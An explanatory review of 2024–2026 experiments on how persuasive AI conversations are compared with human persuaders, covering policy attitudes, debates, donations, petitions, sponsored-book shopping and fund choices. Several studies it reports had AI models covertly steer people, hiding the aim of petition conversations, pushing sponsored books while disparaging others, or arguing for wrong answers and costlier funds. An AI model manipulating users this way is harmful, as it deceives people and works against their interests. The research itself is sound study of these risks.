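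The extra claims are consistent with the idea that information accounts for much of the persuasion. If each claim adds 0.30 percentage points, 17 more would add about 5 points, most of the 6.5-point difference.

An effect of 26 percentage points among opponents is large for this field, but it is still far from the most extreme reading of Altman's prediction, in which an AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything. Everything needed to produce the effect was available by May 2025, and nobody has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

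### Conversations about candidates

Most people have thought little about any one of 707 policies, but they know much more about presidential candidates and usually have firm opinions of them. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk, before a national election, to an AI that supported one of the candidates.

The referees' reports, which *Nature* also published, describe an earlier version of the study in which more than 2,000 participants discussed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and another 500 discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversation had three rounds. According to one referee, the shifts in the presidential experiment were around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of the effect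 remained more than a month later.

Lin and colleagues found the conversations more effective than video advertisements. The 2016 advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved a candidate's rating by a little over 1 point, so a conversation with AI had two to three times the effect. Most of the tenfold gap between AI conversations and advertisements therefore disappears when both are about a famous politician.

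The referees disagreed about how much this mattered. One recommended publication partly because many people assume that opinions of Trump are too strong to change. Another doubted that 2 or 3 points would affect a prominent national election full of competing messages, and noted that the study did not measure turnout or donations. A third said that moving from 100 to 98 is not a meaningful change, and asked how many people had changed sides by crossing the midpoint.

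They also questioned the explanation. Conversations with polite, factual arguments had been more persuasive, but the researchers had not assigned those styles at random, so people who were already open to persuasion might have had more pleasant conversations. The British study avoids this problem by randomising the instructions, and its results also suggest that facts help persuade people. Another objection was the narrow focus on the United States, but the published study includes conversations before elections in Canada and Poland.

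The AI that supported Trump made more false claims than the one that supported Harris. One referee suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation to see whether the effect changed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later did something close to this with conspiracy theories. Another referee thought the warnings of a grave threat to democracy didn't fit chatbots that were polite and fairly accurate, at least compared with cable news or social media.

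### What a survey leaves out

All of these people were study participants, and in most cases they were paid. In the British experiments they could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which suggests real interest. However, they had already agreed to talk to an AI about whatever topic came up. Hackenburg and colleagues think it is unclear whether people would keep up a demanding political conversation outside a survey.

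The sample is probably a smaller problem. The British participants did not represent the whole population, but the main results hardly changed when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population on age, sex and education.

Participants may also say they have changed their minds because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such guessing has little effect in online experiments. Their own results also suggest this, since people who wanted to please the researchers should have offered to share the conspiracy theories as well as saying they believed them.

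A more serious limitation is that nobody argued the other side. In an election or a public argument, people who hear one side's case soon hear the other's, and this can matter a lot. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation of the same kind more than reversed the effect of the first. Opponents can also attack the persuader. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased, and any campaign that used a chatbot would invite accusations of bias.

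Competing arguments may help explain why some effects fade faster than others. One month after talking to GPT-4o about a policy, people retained only 36–42% of the initial shift, or between 3 and 4 percentage points. The effect on conspiracy beliefs was about as large after two months as on the day of the conversation. People often hear arguments about tax or immigration, but someone who has learned why a photograph of the moon landing looks strange may never hear a rebuttal. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief.

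Finally, none of these studies had human persuaders as a main comparison. They show that a conversation with AI can change minds, and by roughly how much, but a well-informed person might have done just as well in the same nine minutes.

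## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

Researchers first compared AI with skilled human persuaders in formal debate, which already had rules, judges and champions.

### Formal debate

In 2012 IBM began work on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of components rather than a single language model. One component searched about 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence. Another drew on general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, such as the point that bans can create black markets. A third listed claims the opponent might make and found a rebuttal for each, and a final one assembled the speeches from templates.

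In Project Debater's format, each side prepares for 15 minutes, then gives two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing speech of up to two minutes. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. At its public debut in February 2019, the system argued for subsidising preschool and lost to Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion.

The vote was a poor measure of ability because 79% of the audience already supported subsidies and only 13% opposed them. Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. For a broader test, Slonim and colleagues asked online reviewers to rate speeches on 78 motions without telling them the source of each speech. Project Debater's opening speeches scored well above those from other automatic systems, and close to but significantly below those of expert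 debaters. Slonim says in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system was "still somewhat inferior on average" to the experts. His team concluded that humans still prevailed in debate, unlike in chess.

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a team of cooperating language-model agents that performed about as well as humans, based on 200 matches involving ten human debaters and several AI systems. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, held 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. For each anonymised debate, five people chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

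The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by average score. The win rate presumably counts individual verdicts, since 51.2% of 100 debates is not a whole number. Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%, so the result is a draw. The ranking is even less certain, because each human took part in only about five debates. Presentation may have helped the model's average score. The model generally beat the humans on qualities such as clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most qualities of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

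### Winning a debate and changing a mind

Debate judges decide who argued better, and they often try to set their own opinions aside. A persuasion experiment measures only the speaker's effect on listeners' opinions. The two results can differ because a committed monarchist can admit that a republican gave the better speech and remain a monarchist.

Belluzzo and colleagues recorded which side raters picked as the winner and how the raters' own views changed. Raters tended to shift towards the side they had picked, whether that side was the model or a human. It is unclear whether a good performance changed their minds or whether coming to agree with a side made them more inclined to call it the winner.

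Debaters also face an opponent, so two excellent debaters may each have a large effect on the audience and leave average opinion where it started. Much of their skill lies in rebutting a rival, whereas a persuader in conversation has to answer the listener's doubts. Llama's draw shows that a 2024 model could argue about as well as experienced debaters, but it doesn't show which of them would change more minds by talking to people directly.

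### Persuaders with money at stake

Human persuaders in an experiment may lose simply because they have no reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; originally Schoenegger et al.) therefore paid human persuaders for success. The first of their two experiments had 1,242 participants, some of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, without knowing which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

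Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so comparing them with the results of people who took the quiz alone gives a better idea of the effect of persuasion.

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
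|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

The human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when they told the truth and lowered it by the same amount when they lied. Under the same conditions, Claude raised it by 12.2 points, about one and a half times as much, and lowered it by 15.1 points, almost twice as much.

The result did not fully hold for another model, DeepSeek v3, which did significantly better than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek in a second experiment that had no human persuaders, so they compared it with those from the first.

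Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each question, which leaves about 4 points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently stuck to a right answer against Claude's advice, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Doing the same against a human persuader's advice made almost no difference. People seem to have learned within ten questions that Claude was unreliable, which they would have little chance to do in a single conversation about a single policy.

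Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confidence explains part of its success. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and persuaders who used more of them tended to succeed more often. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and DeepSeek used such words even more often and persuaded less. The difference in length is more striking, with Claude writing about 70 words per chat and the human persuaders 14. The humans had a reason to try, but they were ordinary online workers with no special skill or preparation, and it is unsurprising that a few short sentences did worse than a paragraph.

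### Five groups of human persuaders

The most demanding contest so far is the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders. The first version, from June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the revised version has the narrower title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

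Three of the experiments were about ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or ban social media for under-16s. They followed the standard design, using typed conversations with a median length of six turns. They used several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were given the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier British study.

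The human persuaders came from five groups, each after the first chosen to answer an objection to the previous one. The first was a representative sample of British online workers. Because such people may be bad at persuasion, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 conversations, then invited back roughly the top tenth as "selected laypeople". They took the idea from forecasting tournaments, where a small group of "superforecasters" beats other participants year after year.

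Neither group had professional training, so the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose debaters because facts had been persuasive in earlier experiments and debaters train to produce facts quickly. The debaters voted on which policy positions would be easiest to argue, and everyone else then had to use the same ones. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching and a second attempt. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

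| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople (87) | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
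| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice, choice of positions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Persuaders' pay depended on how their effect compared with AI's, and one who equalled AI would have earned £15 per conversation. This gave the debaters a direct financial reason to beat AI.

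AI's lead over every group was statistically significant. Selection and training made people more persuasive. The debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random laypeople, and laypeople selected through the tournament did almost as well as the debaters and slightly better than the canvassers. But AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over random laypeople.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was significant in 46 of the 49 groups of listeners the researchers checked. The lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed more than most (8.7 points) than among those who agreed more than most (3.7 points). It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

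#### Whether any individual matched AI

A group's average doesn't show how well its best persuader did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters, counting coached debaters twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, which is 4.0 points below AI's average in the same experiments.

Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group's average to reduce the influence of luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were nominally above AI at the usual significance threshold, but chance alone would produce about 16 if every debater were equal to AI.

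This is good evidence that few or none of the participants were as persuasive as AI, but weaker evidence about one exceptional person. If individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points (again an assumption for illustration), the average of 18 conversations has a standard error of almost 5 points, which is as large as AI's lead. The experiment could not even detect real differences in skill among the elite debaters, only some of whom had won world championships.

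### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Players of some board games improved after they studied AI systems that had beaten the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could improve at persuasion in the same way. The 43 returning debaters had previously received no feedback on how persuasive they were. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each had shifted the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

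After a day of coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have risen at all. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The table's figure of 4.6 for uncoached debaters uses AI's average over three experiments.) People might still learn more from AI with more time, since players of board games have spent years with superhuman programs.

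The researchers also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. In the first experiment, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the second, the researchers gave the AI a target of 51 words and a delay of 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, but models did not reliably keep to a word limit. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day:

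next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of the sample already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through. To finish at 51, it has to average 42 from then on, so the researchers ask for 42. The actual messages averaged about 55 words, close to the target.

With both limits in place, AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters (the difference was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). AI was 4.2 points more persuasive without the limits than with them.

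The experiment limited the length of the AI's replies and delayed them at the same time, so it can't show which limit mattered more. It may also understate how persuasive a slow, brief AI could be. The AI's basic strategy was to provide as much information as possible, and someone trying to persuade in 51 words would probably choose a different one.

### The claim-density explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won because it gave listeners more facts. AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasive effects (R² = 0.89).

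Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers slowed the AI down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the listener felt understood fell by only half as much, and the AI seemed more human. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI at full speed was small and not significant.

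The R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it looks because it describes the averages of a small number of groups, and averages fit a trend far more closely than individual conversations do. The number of claims also was not assigned at random. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words and usually had more ability or preparation, and these differences may explain part of the correlation.

One result also fits the claim-density explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 54%, or about 1.6, from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive with 37 claims than with 12. At the same rate on a logarithmic scale, the slowed AI would have been about 3.5 pp ahead of the coached debaters, but they tied. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose or explained their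 claims better. Claim density probably explains most of AI's lead at full speed, but not everything that makes a persuader effective.

### Whether speed and volume count as better persuasion

At human speed, AI did no better than well-prepared debaters. If it wins only by writing more and faster, some people will say it is not a better persuader. Most people think of persuasive skill as something else, such as sensing what troubles a listener and finding an argument that addresses it. These results don't suggest that AI is better than skilled people at that.

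The size of the lead also depends on the medium, because speech would make the humans faster and the AI slower. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150. An AI would need about two minutes to say aloud what it wrote in an instant, and a listener would probably interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and nobody could type while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. A campaign with a well-organised file of facts could produce long replies quickly without any AI.

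The counterargument is that speed is part of ability in most contests. Chess programs examine far more positions than any human can, and few people call their wins unfair for that reason. A campaign or charity that pays for persuasion cares about the result, so it has no reason to make its AI wait 92 seconds. Producing 37 relevant claims about whatever a stranger brings up also takes wide knowledge, not just fast typing. The coached debaters produced fewer than five, even though they knew that facts worked and had 16 hours of paid preparation.

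The tie is itself impressive. The opponents were among the best debaters in the world, had weeks of notice, and argued positions they had chosen. AI matched them without its main advantage and without special preparation for any of the ten subjects.

A test of what AI can achieve in a typed conversation should count how much the AI writes, because real users get the full-speed version. The slowed version is the fairer test of whether AI understands people better than skilled persuaders do, and it shows parity. An advantage in insight would carry over to a phone call or a negotiation, but an advantage in volume may not.

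Making more claims helps listeners only if the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### The donation contest

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers, paid £140 an hour, competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. Potential donors had a typed conversation, typically five turns over ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

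In the revised version of the study, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. In the June version, these effects were 17.2 and 6.4 points. The bonus was £1, so on the revised figures the AI raised about 21 pence extra per person and the canvassers about 7.

In this contest, the canvassers argued for a cause that their firm had raised money for over several years. This addresses the complaint that debaters and canvassers in the policy conversations were arguing about subjects outside their work. But canvassers normally meet people face to face, and typing removes any advantage they get from a smile or a uniform. The listeners were also deciding about a small windfall, which is easier to part with than money they already had.

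Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotion or helping people plan how they would act, although the AI's instructions covered only one. The AI may have used all seven, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything, so the ratings are weak evidence of which methods worked.

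### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. A median of ten months had passed since the first two experiments, five months since the canvassers' policy conversations, and four and a half months since the donation contest. They did not preregister the follow-up, so they could have chosen the analysis after seeing the data, although they say they reused the preregistered statistical models.

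AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. People in the donation contest received another £1 and the same choice as before, and the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave.

The loss is large, but the 1.9-point effect that remained five to ten months after a single typed conversation with AI is larger than the immediate effect of a presidential campaign's advertisement in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors AI, since a policy is easier to argue about than a famous candidate. It is unclear whether the conversations with humans had any effect that lasted this long.

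The result for donations is less damaging to AI than it seems, because a fundraiser needs someone to give once, or to sign up for regular payments, and doesn't need the donor's mood to last. Fading matters much more to an election campaign, which would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

### Objections and the researchers' replies

Every persuader in the study was a stranger to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. A friend's recommendation can succeed with hardly any facts. The study also did not test AI that the listener already knew, such as an assistant they had relied on for a year.

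Listeners also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and AI might lose some of its advantage if it had to identify itself. The researchers reply that, in an earlier experiment, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That experiment tested single messages, so a label could matter more in a long conversation, where people decide turn by turn whether to keep listening.

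The restriction to text may be the most important limitation, and the new title reflects it. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people might do better, or worse, by voice, on video or in person, where rapport and the persuader's standing may count for more. They cite two findings that make a large difference less likely: political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding comes from a contest between people and AI or accounts for the slower pace of information in speech. The researchers also cite work on American campaigns that text voters and on political messaging over WhatsApp in India and Brazil, so persuasion by text is also common outside experiments.

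The listeners earned about £12 an hour through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers note that Prolific has done better than rival platforms in tests of data quality. In the first two experiments, listeners with a human persuader were more likely to leave before the final questions, but AI's lead remained above zero even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left. The researchers concede that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from people outside a paid survey.

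The stakes were also low. Changing an answer about the pension age had no consequences for participants, and they could give away at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when people choose a candidate, make large or regular donations, or decide whether to follow public-health advice.

The researchers published the data behind their results, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they released only 24 example transcripts of the conversations. They withheld the rest under an AI Security Institute policy, because the transcripts often contain personal details and someone could use them, together with the recorded changes in opinion, to train a more persuasive AI. Other researchers therefore can't do their own count of the claims on which the main explanation depends.

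Finally, the contest included no politicians, negotiators or top salespeople. The researchers' best answer is that the human results fell in a narrow range. Four kinds of people, with very different pay and preparation, had average effects between 4.7 and 8.3 points, and coaching added little. To equal AI, a gifted salesperson would have to beat the elite debaters by more than the debaters beat random laypeople. That seems unlikely in a typed exchange about pensions, but much less so in person, with a deal to close and several meetings to close it. Hackenburg and colleagues have changed the wording of their conclusion accordingly. In June, they compared AI with "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", but the revised version refers to "the expert humans we tested".

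## Experiments that measure actions instead of opinions

The "strange outcomes" Altman warned of presumably depend on what people do, such as how they vote, what they buy and who they give money to. An AI that only changed people's survey answers would have very little effect.

People can change their opinion without acting on it, because acting takes effort or money. Caffier and colleagues contrast donating with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude. People can also act without changing their opinion. Suppose people only bother to sign a petition if they rate it 80 out of 100 or higher. A chatbot that moves someone from 30 to 45 has changed their opinion a lot but gained no signature. If it reminds someone already at 85 that the petition exists, it may gain a signature without changing their opinion.

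### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of political action. Its two preregistered experiments, run in Britain in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. They used real petitions from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society and Save the Children, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

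Each participant rated a petition and the organisation behind it, then had a typed conversation with a leading AI model for about seven minutes on average. The researchers instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

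| Action | Effect in first experiment | Effect in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | 4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to the petition's organisation | 11.3 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | 2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The donation effect was about 8 pence per person, or 12 pence among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. The extra clicks came partly from a single petition on child poverty, and the effect was not significant without it. The charity money in the third row came from the researchers or from the clicking task, so directing it to one organisation cost participants nothing.

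It is unclear why the effect on signing was larger in the second experiment. The researchers had changed the persuasive strategies, some of the AI models and two of the eight petitions. The new strategies can't be the whole explanation, because an instruction to give facts about the issue, which they used in both experiments, also had a larger effect in the second (about 16 percentage points, compared with 12).

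Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments, some of which used face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were similar or larger. But the earlier experiments varied widely, and the political-action study had no human persuaders of its own. The study shows that AI can get people to act, but not that it does so better than a person would.

### Different routes to opinions and actions

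The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

These correlations are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval for the second is even wider. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show whether the people who signed were the ones who had changed their minds.

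There is better evidence that opinions and actions differ in how they relate to what participants said they had learned. In the first experiment, versions that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not gain more signatures (−0.15). The second experiment produced almost the same correlations.

The second experiment also tested eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to gain signatures, raising signing by 16.2 pp. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 pp, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 pp. The most effective instruction described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them, which raised signing by 23.7 pp. The choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for opinions,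 because every strategy raised signing substantially while some had no significant effect on opinions.

An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on opinion and behaviour differed. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while behaviour changed mainly among those who did. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act "mobilisation". A 19.7 pp rise in signing therefore does not mean that AI changed the minds of a fifth of the audience, and a campaign that wants signatures may do best by talking to its own supporters.

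AI beat debaters by supplying facts, which seem to influence actions less than opinions, so those contests are limited evidence of its ability to get people to act. Its lead over professional fundraisers in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation contest is better evidence that AI can also beat skilled people at this.

Results from one kind of action may not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on policy, investment and health in Britain, the United States and India. Compared with slanted information cards, the AI made people more willing to sign a petition but no more willing to donate. It made them more willing to stake a bonus on an investment plan but no more willing to consult a financial adviser. In health, it could change which food supplement people preferred, but it made them no more likely to give up money for a trial or consult a health adviser.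 Participants didn't know that the charities, funds and supplements were invented.

### Sponsored books

Persuasion is easier in shopping, because the customer has already decided to choose something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Of the books they saw, a computer had randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

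Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these had no further conditions, another added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the third added instructions for the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

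| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who talked to the secretive one reported any bias. People who did notice bias could usually name the right books.

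Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search. But the search page hardly promoted anything, since its rate of 22.4% was not significantly above chance. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison because it differed from the persuasive one only in not trying to persuade, and the gap between them was still 34.4 percentage points. No human salesperson took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good bookseller would have done as well.

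The chatbots worked partly by making books without a sponsor less appealing. They attached warnings to these books or described them in a few flat words, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Outright false claims were rare. The link may not be causal, because the models chose these tactics themselves. Customers would find the tactics hard to spot, and the labels didn't reveal them. Sponsored choices were 5.7 pp lower with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

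After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpreted this as persuasion having created real conviction. It could equally mean that most people didn't care much about any of the books, since they preferred $1 to a book that cost several times as much in a shop. Steering people between things they barely want is easier than getting them to buy something they hadn't planned to buy.

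When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had originally kept it. The share hardly changed in the search group.

### Choosing between two funds

Nobody can say that a reader chose the wrong novel. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer. Participants in this experiment, run from the University of Bayreuth in April and May 2026, first decided how much of a regular income to invest in an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees:

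final value = (amount invested − order commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

One provider charged a commission of 2 units on each investment and a management fee of 9%, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests 100 units at a time has 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units left before growth with the first provider and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. Growth is the same for both, so the second is better whatever the market does. The first is better for investments of less than about 67 units.

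The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a provider to promote. The AI adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
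| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Working financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The bank's chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Ordinary people also moved choices in both directions, but significantly less than the chatbot did, by 9.9 and 13.6 points. The professionals came closer to the chatbot. In an exploratory test with 200 investors, its lead over them was only weakly significant for the better fund and not significant for the worse one.

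Greubel and colleagues are unsure why the AI did better than the human advisers. It sent about as many messages as they did and mostly used the same argument, about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the AI's conversations as more persuasive, and this rating accounts for much of the gap. GPT-5 mini was rating its own conversations, but another company's model gave similar results. Skill at arithmetic may also have helped. The model found the better fund 99% of the time when asked directly, whereas more than a third of unadvised investors got it wrong, and many lay advisers may have been just as confused. The investors also knew whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot, and some may have trusted a chatbot more than a person with a calculation.

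Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice made no detectable difference. But they did not learn which fund the bank wanted them to choose, so even a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct. Investors were also fairly satisfied with bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

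### Stakes, commitment and duration

| Experiment | What the action cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions | Name, email address and future emails, or part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Conversation of about 7 minutes |
| Books | Nothing, then a choice between the book and $1 | About 11 minutes for the whole study |
| Funds | About 9 pence at most, on average, for choosing the worse fund | About 14 minutes for the whole study |

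The last cost is based on the fund experiment's fees and the index's average growth. An investor who put in the full 100 units and chose the wrong provider could expect to lose about 6 pence. Few people would work hard to avoid a loss that small, or check a chatbot's arithmetic. Real savers can lose far more, because small differences in fees compound over decades, but they can also spend a week on the decision and ask someone else.

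The petition experiments come closest to real life, because signing was what the organisations wanted and gave them a way to contact the person again. The book experiment resembles asking a shop assistant to suggest one of many similar products, and the fund experiment resembles comparing phone tariffs or savings accounts whose prices are hard to work out. None of them is much like buying a house, changing a medical treatment or leaving a job, where people have more to lose and usually talk to others first.

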